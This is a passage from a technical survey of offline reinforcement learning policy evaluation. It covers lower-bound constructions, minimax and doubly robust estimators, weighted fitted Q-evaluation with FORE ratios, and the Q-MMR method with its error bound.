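where φ is a recorded feature vector at level h and φ′ is the one that the target policy reaches at level h from a record one level earlier (or from the start, if h = 1). Their bound on the squared error is proportional to the product of all the C_h. If the target policy takes action 2, the product in the example is 8 × 4⁹, or about 2.1 million. This is exactly N times the variance of the estimate.

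Another construction also requires a sample size exponential in H, with data from a single behaviour policy and non-zero rewards only at the end of the episode. It makes only the target policy's Q-function linear, whereas the main theorem holds even when every policy's Q-function is linear. Some weakening of the theorem is unavoidable in this setting, because data from a policy always suffice to evaluate that same policy.

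### A discounted version that unlimited data cannot solve

In the example above, an analyst with unlimited data can recover J by solving the last level first, since it has no future value to estimate, and then working backwards. A discounted process has no last level. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) uses this to reduce the construction to two states and one feature.

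This example uses the process with a missing state from the previous section. All records come from state A, which has reward 0 and leads to state B, where the reward r is unknown. The example adds a feature equal to γ in A and 1 in B, which represents Q in both states because Q is the feature times r/(1 − γ) for any r. The records show only that A is worth γ times as much as B, which the feature already implies, so the unavoidable error of 4.5 at γ = 0.9 remains.

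The matrix that LSTD must invert is exactly zero, even though coverage looks excellent by the usual measures. The feature's second moment in the data is 0.81, and the mean-feature coefficient is 1.21 if the process starts in state A. Using p copies of the process extends the result to p features.

Results for H steps usually carry over to discounted problems with H replaced by about 1/(1 − γ). But here the required sample size is exponential for the H-step problem and infinite for the discounted one. Amortila and colleagues leave open whether this difference is fundamental.

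### Bounded density ratios are not enough

Both constructions depend on states that the target policy visits but the data omit, so their density ratios are infinite. Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that realizability is insufficient even when density ratios are bounded, but a proof seemed beyond the techniques then available. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

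The construction requires random transitions. When transitions are deterministic, there is no double-sampling problem, and minimising the naive Bellman loss succeeds under realizability and bounded density ratios.

From the start state, action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2, which the target policy takes, leads to a random member of a hidden "planted" subset of a large set of intermediate states. A planted state leads to X or Y, and an unplanted one leads to Z or Y. W, X, Y and Z each lead only back to themselves, with reward 1 in X and 0 in Y. There are two families of problems, each with one problem for every possible planted subset of the given size.

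| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the target policy at γ = 0.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

All intermediate states in a problem have the same value, so Q does not depend on which ones are planted. Two functions, f₁ for family 1 and f₂ for family 2, are therefore enough for F to contain Q in every problem.

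Half of the records are drawn uniformly from the intermediate states, an eighth come from the start state, and the rest come from W, X and Y. No record starts from state Z, so the data don't include its reward. The target policy never reaches Z, and the density ratio is at most 16.

In both families, a record from a random intermediate state leads to X with probability 1/8, to Y with probability 1/2 and to Z with probability 3/8. Only repeated visits to the same state help distinguish the families. For example, two visits to the same state lead once to Y and once to Z with probability 3/16 in family 1 and 3/8 in family 2. A few dozen repeats would identify the family, but with S states, repeats become common only once n is of order √S.

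Foster and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the families is at most 1/2 as long as n ≤ (S − 5)^(1/3)/20. With 10¹⁷ states, this holds for up to about 23,000 records, more than the 21,490 patient-days in the steroid study. Every estimator is then off by at least 1 with probability at least 1/4 on some problem in the two families. Running the target policy itself a few hundred times would be enough to estimate its value with a smaller error.

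The main theorem states that with fewer than about S^(1/3) records, every policy-learning algorithm falls short of the best policy by a constant multiple of 1/(1 − γ) on some problem. Action 1 has a known value of 3.04, so choosing the better action requires knowing whether action 2 is worth 2.03 or 4.05. An accurate estimate of action 2's value would identify the better action, so the result for policy evaluation follows.

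No policy could have produced these data, because the unplanted states are unreachable. A second theorem avoids this objection by using a mixture of distributions that policies do produce, and by replacing Z with further layers of planted and unplanted states. Up to constants, the required sample size is the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). Foster and colleagues state this theorem for policy learning, and spell out the extension to evaluation only for their main theorem.

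### Zero misspecification, incomplete class

The Bellman images show why estimation can fail even when the class contains Q. Suppose the true problem is in family 2 and γ = 0.9. The wrong candidate f₁ equals 2.25 in every intermediate state. Its image Tf₁ is 4.5 in planted states and 1.5 in unplanted ones, so it reveals the hidden subset and lies outside F. The Bellman error f₁ − Tf₁ is −2.25 in the planted states, which make up a quarter of the intermediate states, and +0.75 in the rest, so it averages exactly zero in the data. The target policy visits only planted states, where the errors are all negative and cannot cancel, so f₁ understates J by 2.03.

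The misspecification error is therefore 0, and the inherent Bellman error is 0.92. f₁ is the member of F nearest to Tf₁, so the corrected loss in Bellman residual minimisation is zero for both candidates (β = 1 in Zanette's notation). Both candidates also satisfy LSTD's moment equations when f₁ and f₂ are the features, so the matrix A is singular.

Making the class complete would remove the tie, but the class would then need a separate image for every possible planted subset. With only 100 intermediate states, 25 of them planted, that is about 2.4 × 10²³ functions. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the sample size in the usual bounds. A second class G that is certain to contain the images has the same problem, as does a class of density ratios, since the density ratio also depends on the planted subset.

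Records from unplanted states make estimation hard, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If every intermediate record came from a planted state, estimating the chance of X would be trivial. A bound on the density ratio guarantees enough records from the states the target policy reaches, but it does not limit how many misleading records come from other states.

### Whole trajectories and general classes

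Hospital records contain whole trajectories, whereas these theorems concern separate transitions. A trajectory from the start state through a planted state to X would show the reward of action 2 directly. But in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove that trajectories do not help in the worst case when F is a general class that contains the target policy's Q-function.

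Their analysis starts from states that no member of F can tell apart. If each state appears at most once in the data, the analyst has little choice but to merge such states. Merging produces an aggregated process, whose transition probabilities are averages weighted by the data. The aggregated coverage coefficient C̄ compares where the target policy goes in that process with where the data are. For an accuracy of ε, the worst-case sample size is at least of order C̄/ε, up to logarithms, and a sample of order

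C̄H⁶ log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴

is enough.

C̄ can be exponentially larger than the ordinary density ratio. In one example, each step has three states, x, y and z, and F does not distinguish x from y. The target policy's action leads from x to y and from y to z, and z always leads back to itself. The other action leaves x and y unchanged with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to z. The behaviour policy takes the target policy's action with probability only 1/H². Half of the trajectories start in z, and nearly all the others start in x.

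The target policy is always in z from the third step on, and at least half the data at each step comes from z, so the maximum density ratio is only of order H³. But most records from the merged group come from x, where the target policy's action leads to y, which is also in the group. The target policy therefore seems to remain in the group in the aggregated process. For H = 20, the aggregated process puts it there with probability about 9% at the last step, compared with about one in a million in the data.

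This gives an exponential lower bound for separate transitions, even when they come from a single behaviour policy. Jia and colleagues extend the bound to trajectories by replacing each step with K copies. In all but the last copy, action 1 leaves the state unchanged and action 2 redraws it from that step's data distribution. The behaviour policy takes each action with probability 1/2, so with K = 21 the chance that a step passes without any redraw is about one in a million. The trajectory therefore gives almost no information beyond what a set of separate transitions would give. The target policy always takes action 1, so its value does not change, and the maximum density ratio at most doubles.

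The resulting problems have two actions, a class of two functions and density ratios of order H³. Evaluating a policy on them still requires exponentially many trajectories in H, as importance sampling does without any function class.

### Trajectories and linear classes

The result changes if the Q-functions of all policies are linear in p known features, not just the target policy's. For H-step problems with rewards in [0, 1], Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, prove that

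n of order C₀⁵H⁷p³/ε²

trajectories are enough to estimate J to within ε, up to logarithms. C₀ is the maximum density ratio over all policies, and the analyst must know the behaviour policy. For C₀ = 2, H = 10, p = 20 and ε = 1, the expression is about 2.6 trillion, so the result separates polynomial from exponential growth but does not give a practical sample size.

The proof restores Bellman completeness by skipping states where the choice of action hardly matters. In one example, an action called "up" has reward 1 and no later reward, while "down" has reward 0.5 and leads to a state worth 0.5. Both actions are worth 1 under every policy, so a single feature φ can be 1 for both and 0.5 in the later state. For a candidate f = θφ, the Bellman image Tf is 1 for "up" and 0.5 + 0.5θ for "down". Every function in the class gives the two actions equal values, so Tf is in the class only if θ =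 1.

The range of a state is the largest difference between the Q-values of two actions in that state, over all policies. The method skips states whose range is below a threshold α, accepting whatever action the behaviour policy took there. The regression target is the sum of the recorded rewards up to the first state that is not skipped, plus the fitted value at that state. With the right skipping rule, the expected target is always linear in the features. Skipping changes J by at most Hα. A smaller α requires a class with larger parameters, but this increases the sample size only logarithmically.

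The method needs trajectories because its target depends on several consecutive states. In the main construction of Foster and colleagues, the two actions have different effects only in the start state, so the method would skip every later state. With trajectories, the target would be the total recorded reward after the start.

The analyst does not know the ranges, but about Hp² parameters are enough to describe a suitable skipping rule. The method considers all such rules and discards any that leave the fitted values too uncertain after the regressions. For each remaining rule, it compares the target policy with a version that follows the behaviour policy in skipped states. It then selects the rule for which the two policies differ least in average fitted value on the recorded states. The analyst must know the behaviour policy to make this comparison. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally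 efficient way to do the search.

Their summary of known results also lists evaluation from trajectories as impossible for general classes that contain every policy's Q-function, citing Foster and colleagues. But Foster and colleagues proved their theorems for separate transitions and explicitly left the case of trajectories open.

### How special the hard problems are

Lower bounds describe the worst problem in a family, and Jia and colleagues stress that not every problem is a worst case. Some of the constructions depend on exact coincidences. If just 1% of the records in the planted-subset problem came from state Z, 300 transitions would include its reward with probability 95%, and observing it once would identify the family. However, Wang and colleagues note that experiments have also found errors that grow from step to step.

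An analyst can look for the conditions that make these problems hard. In each construction, a quantity other than the density ratio is very large, so checking the density ratio alone is not enough.

| Construction | Maximum density ratio | Large quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | infinite | product of the C_h, about 2(p/2)ᴴ |
| Amortila and colleagues | infinite | 1/σ, infinite because LSTD's matrix A is zero |
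| Foster and colleagues | 16 | 1/σ, infinite for the features f₁ and f₂ |
| Jia and colleagues | order H³ | aggregated coverage C̄, about 2ᴴ |

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the rescaled LSTD matrix, which also appears in the approximation factors for misspecified linear classes. The quantities in the first three rows depend only on averages of features at recorded states and their successors, so the analyst can estimate them without repeated visits to any state. In the last row, the analyst can estimate the transition probabilities between groups. The warning sign is that, under these estimates, the target policy is in the merged group at the last step 9% of the time, but the records contain almost no examples of that group at that step.

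If the product of the C_h is moderate, Wang and colleagues' bound guarantees that linear fitted Q-evaluation succeeds with a polynomial sample size, even if the class is not complete. A large product does not prove that evaluation is impossible, since individual rewards can make it possible in cases where LSTD fails, as in the two-state example at γ = 5/6.

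## Estimators that also use a class of density ratios

The lower bounds above apply when the analyst knows only that F contains Q. Some estimators also assume that a class W of candidate density ratios contains the true ratio w = d/μ. Where a small W is plausible, the two realizability assumptions together can replace Bellman completeness. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because in the planted-subset problem any W certain to contain w would be too large to help.

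### Two minimax estimators

In terms of the density ratio, the Bellman-error identity is

J(f) − J = (1/(1 − γ)) · E_μ[w(f − Tf)].

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive two estimators from it. The first, minimax Q-function learning, uses the members of W as tests of a candidate f. For h in W, let

L(f, h) = E_μ[h(s, a) · (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))].

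As in Zanette and Wainwright's tests, one next state per record is enough to estimate L. The estimator chooses the f̂ in F whose largest |L̂(f, h)| over W is smallest, and reports J(f̂). If W contains w, one of the tests measures the error in J directly, and so for every f

|J(f) − J| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · max over h in W of |L(f, h)|.

The right-hand side is zero at f = Q, so if F contains Q, it is also zero at f̂ when the data are unlimited. Since L is linear in h, w only needs to be a weighted average of members of W.

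Minimax weight learning swaps the roles of the two classes. The occupancy satisfies E_d[f] = (1 − γ)J(f) + γE_d[Pf] for every f, so the true ratio makes

U(h, f) = (1 − γ)J(f) − E_μ[h(f − γPf)]

equal to zero for every f. The estimator chooses the ĥ in W whose largest |U| over F is smallest, and estimates J by the average of ĥ·r divided by 1 − γ. Since Q − γPQ = R, setting f = Q gives

U(h, Q) = (1 − γ)J − E_μ[hR],

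which is again the error in J, multiplied by 1 − γ. The rewards play no part in choosing ĥ. A hospital could therefore use one fitted ratio to evaluate both survival and cost, as long as F contains the Q-function for each. Neither method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. When F and W are the same linear class, both methods give the same estimate of J as LSTD.

For finite classes, the concentration step is an application of Bernstein's inequality to all pairs (f, h) at once. Let C be the largest value of E_μ[h²] over W. If both classes contain their targets, the leading term of the bound for minimax Q-function learning is

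(2/(1 − γ)²) · √(2C log(2|F||W|/δ) / n).

With γ = 0.9, C = 4, δ = 0.05 and log|F| = log|W| = 106, this is 8.3 for a million transitions, close to the 8.9 for fitted Q-evaluation in the earlier numerical example. But fitted Q-evaluation also has a bias from the inherent Bellman error, which is absent here.

### Estimating J without recovering Q

The size of the test class determines which conditions the other function must satisfy. In minimax weight learning, if F contains only Q, it is enough for W to contain the constant function (1 − γ)J/E_μ[R]. If F instead contains every function of a patient's whole history, the only solution is the importance-sampling weight, which has exponential variance. Enlarging F makes it more likely to contain Q but requires the weights to correct more differences between the two distributions.

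Similarly, a small W can give the right J with the wrong Q-function. If W contains only w, then for any number a, the function aQ + (1 − a)J passes the test. In the coin example, where Q = (0.45, 1, 0) and J = 0.45, setting a = −1 gives (0.45, −0.1, 0.9). The value at the start is right, but the value for tails is higher than the value for heads.

Recovering Q requires more tests. Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues (2021), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a sufficient condition for each kind of error. To control the root-mean-square error of f̂, they require that for every f in F the class W contains a multiple of some function h_f satisfying

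E_μ[h_f (g − γPg)] = E_μ[(f − Q)g] for all g.

Setting g = f − Q gives L(f, h_f) = ‖f − Q‖²_μ, so a candidate that passes all the tests must be close to Q. Because this argument bounds only the squared error, the rate for the error itself drops to n^(−1/4). Subtracting a penalty proportional to the mean square of h from the objective restores the n^(−1/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors. The rates below are for classes of finite pseudo-dimension.

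| Assumed besides Q in F | What the theorem controls | Rate | Rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| W contains w | J only | n^(−1/2) | – |
| W contains multiples of all f − Tf | Bellman error of f̂, and J | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| W contains multiples of all h_f | distance from f̂ to Q, and J | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |

The condition in the second row is close to the one that Bellman residual minimisation places on its second class. Enlarging F can break the last two conditions, as it can break completeness. The condition in the first row concerns a single function, w.

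### When approximation errors multiply

Suppose that neither class contains its target. For any h in W, the error of minimax Q-function learning splits into two parts:

(1 − γ)(J(f̂) − J) = E_μ[(w − h)(f̂ − Tf̂)] + L(f̂, h).

The first part is a product of errors, which is small if either the ratio or the Q-function is accurate. With unlimited data, the second part is at most the minimum over f in F of the largest |L(f, h)| over h. This bound can be as large as √C times the smallest Bellman error in F, even when W contains w. If some f in F is within η of Q everywhere, the second part can therefore contribute a bias of up to 19√C η at γ = 0.9, the same factor as for Bellman residual minimisation. It is zero when some f in F satisfies L(f, h) = 0 for every h, as the LSTD solution does for linear classes.

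The doubly robust estimator removes the second part by subtracting an estimate of it:

J_DR(h, f) = J(f) − L(f, h)/(1 − γ).

For any h and f at all, its error with unlimited data is

J_DR(h, f) − J = (1/(1 − γ)) · E_μ[(w − h)(f − Tf)].

The error is at most ‖w − h‖_μ ‖f − Tf‖_μ / (1 − γ), so it is zero if either h = w or f = Q.

The alternating example, where Q = (1, 1), illustrates the product. If the process starts in state 1 and the data weight the states equally, then w = (1.053, 0.947). The table gives the error in J for three candidate Q-functions and three candidate ratios.

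| Candidate f | Constant ratio 1 | Halfway to w | True ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant ratio is within about 5% of the true ratio in both states, yet the error in the first row is half of J. That row's candidate Q-function has large Bellman errors, and dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the product of the ratio error and the Bellman error by ten. The ratio therefore has to be very accurate to offset a Q-function this poor.

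Products also improve the statistical rate. If the ratio and the Q-function each converge like n^(−0.3), the product of their errors shrinks like n^(−0.6), faster than the noise in an average of n records. Uehara and colleagues use this in a version that fits both functions on one half of the data, evaluates the doubly robust formula on the other half, and then swaps the halves. They assume that each class contains its target and can test all members of the other class, and that a small Bellman error implies a small distance from the target. If the product term is small enough, the leading term of the bound is

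(1/(1 − γ)) · √(2σ² log(1/δ) / n), where σ² = E_μ[w²(r + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a))²],

which is the best possible asymptotically. The sizes of F and W appear only in later terms. In the numerical example above, this leading term is at most 0.25 at a million transitions, compared with 8.3.

### Weighting the regressions of fitted Q-evaluation

Van der Laan and Kallus avoid a minimax problem by using the density ratio to correct fitted Q-evaluation. They keep the same targets and regression class, but weight each squared loss by this ratio.

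The weights come from an occupancy with its own discount β, between γ² and 1. Let ξ be the distribution that draws a state from the data and an action from the target policy, and let d_β be the β-discounted occupancy of the target policy when it starts from ξ. Then

d_β = (1 − β)ξ + β d_βP,

where d_βP is the distribution one step later. It follows that d_βP is nowhere more than 1/β times d_β. Write ‖g‖ for the root mean square under d_β. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, every function g satisfies

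‖Pg‖² ≤ E_{d_β}[P(g²)] ≤ ‖g‖²/β.

Applying T to two functions therefore multiplies the distance between them by at most κ = γ/√β, which is below 1 because β > γ². If F is closed and convex, projecting onto it in the same norm cannot increase distances. A regression with weights w_β = d_β/μ computes this projection, so each round of the weighted algorithm is a contraction with modulus κ, even without Bellman completeness.

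With exact weights and unlimited data, the iteration converges to the function f̄ that satisfies f̄ = ΠTf̄, where Π is the weighted projection. Since Q = TQ,

‖f̄ − Q‖ ≤ ‖ΠTf̄ − ΠTQ‖ + ‖ΠQ − Q‖ ≤ κ‖f̄ − Q‖ + ‖ΠQ − Q‖,

and rearranging gives an approximation factor of 1/(1 − κ). For linear classes, Pythagoras' theorem improves this to 1/√(1 − κ²), which is 3.2 at β = γ = 0.9.

Raising β lowers the factor but loosens the bound on the error in J for a given error under d_β. If the process starts from the states in the data, the error in J is at most ‖f̄ − Q‖/√(1 − β). The table shows both effects for γ = 0.9 and a general convex class.

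| β | Modulus κ | Approximation factor | 1/√(1 − β) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.976 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 108 |
| 0.90 | 0.949 | 19.5 | 3.2 | 62 |
| 0.95 | 0.923 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 0.905 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 105 |

As β approaches 1, the factor approaches 10. The last column gives the worst case, and the actual loss in passing to J depends on how much d_β overlaps with the starting states. Larger values of β can also make the weights more variable.

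In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, unweighted LSTD estimates the value of state 2 as 12 instead of 2 at γ = 0.83. With β = 0.83, state 1's share of d_β is 8.5% instead of 50%, and the weighted estimate is 2.03. The factor in the weighted norm is 1.3, below the guaranteed upper bound of 2.4 for linear classes.

Exact weighting removes the bias in J if β = γ, the occupancy starts from the true starting distribution, and F allows adding a small constant to f̄. A linear class with an unpenalised intercept meets the condition on F. Under these conditions, the residual Tf̄ − f̄ must average zero under d, since otherwise shifting f̄ by a constant would improve the fit. The Bellman-error identity then gives J(f̄) = J, even if f̄ is far from Q.

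### What happens when the weights are wrong

In practice the analyst has estimated weights ŵ. Let e = Tf − ΠTf be the part of a target function that F cannot represent. For a linear class, the true weights make e uncorrelated with every g in F. Under the estimated weights, the correlation becomes

E_μ[ŵeg] = E_{d_β}[(ŵ/w_β − 1)eg].

Errors in the weights therefore matter only in combination with e. If F is Bellman-complete, e is always zero and any reasonable weights work. If F contains Q, e is zero at f = Q and small when f is near Q.

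The finite-sample theorem for linear classes contains this interaction explicitly. Let η be the misspecification error and B the inherent Bellman error, both measured under d_β, and let ε_w be the root mean square of ŵ/w_β − 1 under d_β. After K rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the estimate to Q is at most

κ_wᴷ · (initial error) + η/(1 − κ) + (c/(1 − κ_w)) · [εₙ/√λ + (ε_w/λ) · min(B, η/(1 − κ))].

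Here c is a constant, and λ measures how well the estimated weights preserve distances between members of F. The statistical error εₙ is of order √(C(p log n + log(K/δ))/n), where C bounds the true and estimated weights. The modulus κ_w = κ(1 + cε_w/λ) must be below 1, so the weights must be accurate when the discount factor is large.

The last term contains the smaller of the inherent Bellman error and the amplified misspecification error. With κ = 0.949 and η = 0.01, the amplified misspecification error is 0.195. If the inherent Bellman error B is 0.5, the smaller value is therefore 0.195, and a ratio error of 0.1 reduces it to 0.0195 before the other constants are applied. Unweighted fitted Q-evaluation corresponds to ŵ = 1, whose relative error does not shrink as the sample grows.

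For nonlinear convex classes, the theorem uses an exponent α between 0 and 1 that limits how large e can be at a single point when its mean square is small. If F contains Q, the weights contribute a term of order ε_w^(1/(1−α)), so at α = 1/2 a ratio error of 0.1 contributes about 0.01, apart from constants. The theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks of fixed size, because they do not form a convex class. It also assumes the analyst estimates the weights on separate data.

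### Fitting the ratio by iteration

The weights could come from minimax weight learning, but guarantees for recovering the ratio itself again require a rich class of tests. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid this with an iteration for the ratio alone, called FORE. It starts from the constant ratio 1. Each round looks for a function g in a class of log-ratios that minimises

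log(average of e^g over the records) − (1 − β) · (average of g over starting pairs) − β · (weighted average of g over next pairs),

where the weights in the last term are the current ratios. The new ratio is e^g, rescaled to average 1 over the records. The objective is convex in g and uses no rewards.

The exact update in FORE replaces a distribution ν with (1 − β)ξ + βνP, and its fixed point is d_β. Passing two distributions through the same transition cannot increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and mixing both with the same ξ multiplies it by at most β. Each round of FORE then projects the result onto the ratio class in the same divergence. If the class of log-ratios is convex and the ratio class contains w_β, this projection cannot move the result further from w_β, so the iteration converges. In unweighted fitted Q-evaluation, the update and projection are not matched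 in this way.

For log-ratios that are linear in p features, the divergence of the fitted ratio from the truth is at most a constant times

((1 + β)/2)ᴷ · (initial divergence) + ε_KL/(1 − β) + log²n · (p log n + log(1/δ)) / ((1 − β)²n).

The misspecification error ε_KL is the smallest divergence from a member of the ratio class to the true ratio. The bound multiplies ε_KL by 1/(1 − β) and includes no inherent error over the whole class. The relative ratio error ε_w scales as the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a ratio error of order 0.1.

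If F contains Q and the ratio class contains w_β, combining FORE with weighted fitted Q-evaluation recovers both functions as n and the numbers of rounds grow. This is a stronger guarantee than minimax Q-function learning has under the same two realizability conditions, but it also requires F and the class of log-ratios to be convex and bounded, and the true ratio to be bounded above and away from zero on the data. A rule that always gives one particular dose has a ratio of zero on records with any other dose, so the analyst would first have to discard those records.

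The two fitted functions can also go into the doubly robust formula. If ε_w = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the fitted Q-function has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under the occupancy, the bound on the bias in J is about 0.2, compared with about 2 without the ratio correction.

### Experiments

The first experiments on weighted fitted Q-evaluation used exact ratios, so they tested the contraction argument but not how well the weights can be estimated. One used a seven-state problem adapted from Baird, with 100 datasets per setting. The other used randomly generated processes with 100 states, four actions and five features, whose linear class contains Q but is not Bellman-complete. The weighted algorithm stayed stable in both, while the unweighted one converged slowly or diverged as the mismatch grew.

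A third experiment used FORE weights on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with random disturbances, β = γ = 0.98, and 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error in J, on a scale that runs to 150, from 6.00 to 5.15 (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.61 to 1.09). It helped in 44 of the 50 datasets. The policies differed only in how randomly they chose actions, and the weights left an effective sample size of 76%, so the result is evidence of a modest benefit under mild mismatch.

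The paper on FORE includes another problem based on Baird's, in which a one-parameter ratio class contains the true ratio and a one-feature value class contains the true value function. Unweighted fitted Q-evaluation multiplies its error by 2.10 per round, and FORE weights reduce this factor to 0.80. In a second problem, the state and action are real numbers with normally distributed noise, and weighting reduces the factor from 1.22 to 0.68. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the policy value for this second problem over 300 repetitions with 10,000 transitions each.

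| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation with FORE weights | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.319 |
| Rewards reweighted by FORE | 0.428 |
| Rewards reweighted by DualDICE | 0.543 |
| Unweighted fitted Q-evaluation | 41,800 |

DualDICE is another minimax method for estimating density ratios. FORE had the smallest ratio error of the three ratio methods, but minimax weight learning had a smaller error than FORE in the policy value J, as one would expect if estimating J accurately does not require an accurate ratio everywhere. Van der Laan and Kallus built the true ratio and the true Q-function into the classes, so the experiment favours all the methods that use either class and gives no evidence about performance under misspecification.

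### Paying for the second class

Choosing a ratio class is difficult because the ratio w depends on the starting distribution, both policies and the transition probabilities. A change in hospital practice alters w even if patients respond to treatment as before and Q stays the same. If both classes are wrong, the doubly robust formula multiplies the two errors but keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ).

Methods that estimate the density ratio also need it to be bounded, which LSTD does not. Amortila and colleagues describe this requirement as the most naive definition of coverage. Even when the ratio is bounded, large values reduce the effective sample size. In the one-feature problem from the FORE experiments, the ratio is 15.8 in one state and 0.22 in the other six, which implies that 5% of the data come from a state with 79% of the occupancy. The effective sample size is then about 8% of the actual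 one. van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that under weak overlap, estimating the ratio may be harder than estimating the value function.

One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1 and rescale them. In the two-state example at β = γ = 0.9, the exact weights are 0.1 and 1.9. Taking their square roots increases the effective sample size from 55% to 72% and raises the multiplier per round only from 0.91 to 0.95, so the iteration still converges.

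When the data omit some of the pairs that the target policy visits, a modified version of FORE estimates the occupancy only up to the first such pair. For rewards in [0, 1], the value under this truncated occupancy is a lower bound on J, and adding the missing share of the occupancy times 1/(1 − γ) gives an upper bound. If 10% of the occupancy is missing and γ = 0.9, the interval has width 1. In simulations with 10,000 transitions and partial coverage, the modified version estimated the truncated value with a median error of 0.007, compared with 0.315 for ordinary FORE, which is not designed to estimate that value. The method must learn which pairs the data cover, and its classifier must be accurate for every ratio that could arise during the iteration, a requirement similar to completeness.

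## Q-MMR: weighting data points without paying for the size of the class

Q-MMR (Q-function-based moment-matched reweighting) gives each recorded state-action pair its own weight, without using a class of density ratios, and estimates J from the weighted rewards. Li and Jiang prove an error bound that does not depend on the size of F and requires only that F contains Q.

The setting has H steps, no discounting and rewards in [0, 1], so J is at most H. The data are n independent, complete trajectories from one behaviour policy. Each step has its own Q-function and class, both written without a subscript here.

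### Matching one step at a time

Write ⟨·⟩ for an average over the n trajectories. A dummy step 0, with a fixed state-action pair and no reward, precedes the first decision. Its Q-value is J, and its weights w₀ all equal 1. For h = 1, …, H, the method looks for weights wₕ that bring

Δₕ(f) = ⟨wₕ f(sₕ, aₕ)⟩ − ⟨wₕ₋₁ f(sₕ, π)⟩

as close to zero as possible for all f in F at once. The largest |Δₕ(f)| over F is the matching loss Lₕ. The second average describes step h as if the target policy had chosen the action, and the new weights try to reproduce it with the actions that doctors actually chose. If several sets of weights achieve the same loss, the default is the one with the smallest second moment ⟨wₕ²⟩. The estimate is

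Ĵ = Σ ⟨wₕ rₕ⟩.

In the coin-tossing example with one state and two actions, if the class consists of functions of the action alone, the weights must be about 2 on each record with action 1 and 0 on the others, so their second moment is about 2 at every step. Importance-sampling weights meet the same conditions on average, but their second moment at step h is 2ʰ. A smaller class imposes fewer conditions, which allows smaller weights.

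### The proof

Define the noise at step h as

eₕ = rₕ + Q(sₕ₊₁, π) − Q(sₕ, aₕ),

with Q = 0 after the last step. By the Bellman equation, eₕ has mean zero given the trajectory up to (sₕ, aₕ). Its absolute value is at most H.

1. **Replace the rewards.** Substituting rₕ = Q(sₕ, aₕ) − Q(sₕ₊₁, π) + eₕ into the estimate gives Ĵ = Σ ⟨wₕ [Q(sₕ, aₕ) − Q(sₕ₊₁, π)]⟩ + Σ ⟨wₕeₕ⟩, where h runs from 0 to H.
2. **Telescope.** Pair each −⟨wₕ₋₁ Q(sₕ, π)⟩ with ⟨wₕ Q(sₕ, aₕ)⟩ from the next step. Their sum is Δₕ(Q), and the only unpaired term is the Q-value at step 0, which is J. Therefore Ĵ − J = Σ Δₕ(Q) + Σ ⟨wₕeₕ⟩, where the first sum starts at h = 1.
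3. **Bound the mismatch.** Since Q is in F, |Δₕ(Q)| is at most Lₕ.
4. **Bound the noise.** Hold all n trajectories fixed up to (sₕ, aₕ). The weights wₕ are then fixed numbers, and the noise terms are independent across patients with mean zero, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. A union bound covers the H + 1 steps.

With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ − J| ≤ Σ Lₕ + H √(2 log(2(H + 1)/δ) / n) · Σ √⟨wₕ²⟩.

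The proof applies a concentration inequality only to the true Q. Other members of F matter only through Lₕ, which is a maximum over the actual records rather than an estimate of an expected value. Fitted Q-evaluation, by contrast, selects functions by their empirical loss, so its analysis requires that loss to be accurate for every candidate. For log|F| = 106, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound for fitted Q-evaluation contains log(|F|²/δ) = 215, while the bound for Q-MMR contains log(2(H + 1)/δ) = 6.1.

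The new bound is still loose in other ways. If the data come from a deterministic target policy, weights of 1 match exactly and Ĵ is the average total reward. For H = 10 and n = 10,000, the theorem bounds the error by 3.8, while Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the total rewards gives 0.14. The theorem adds the worst-case errors from each step, even though errors at different steps are uncorrelated. Li and Jiang note that Bernstein's inequality would replace the range H in the leading term with a standard deviation.

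### Why n weights do not overfit

A method that fits one number per record can usually fit the noise. Q-MMR avoids this by choosing the weights wₕ before it uses rₕ and sₕ₊₁, whose noise those weights multiply. The next weights, wₕ₊₁, depend on sₕ₊₁, but they multiply the noise in rₕ₊₁ and sₕ₊₂.

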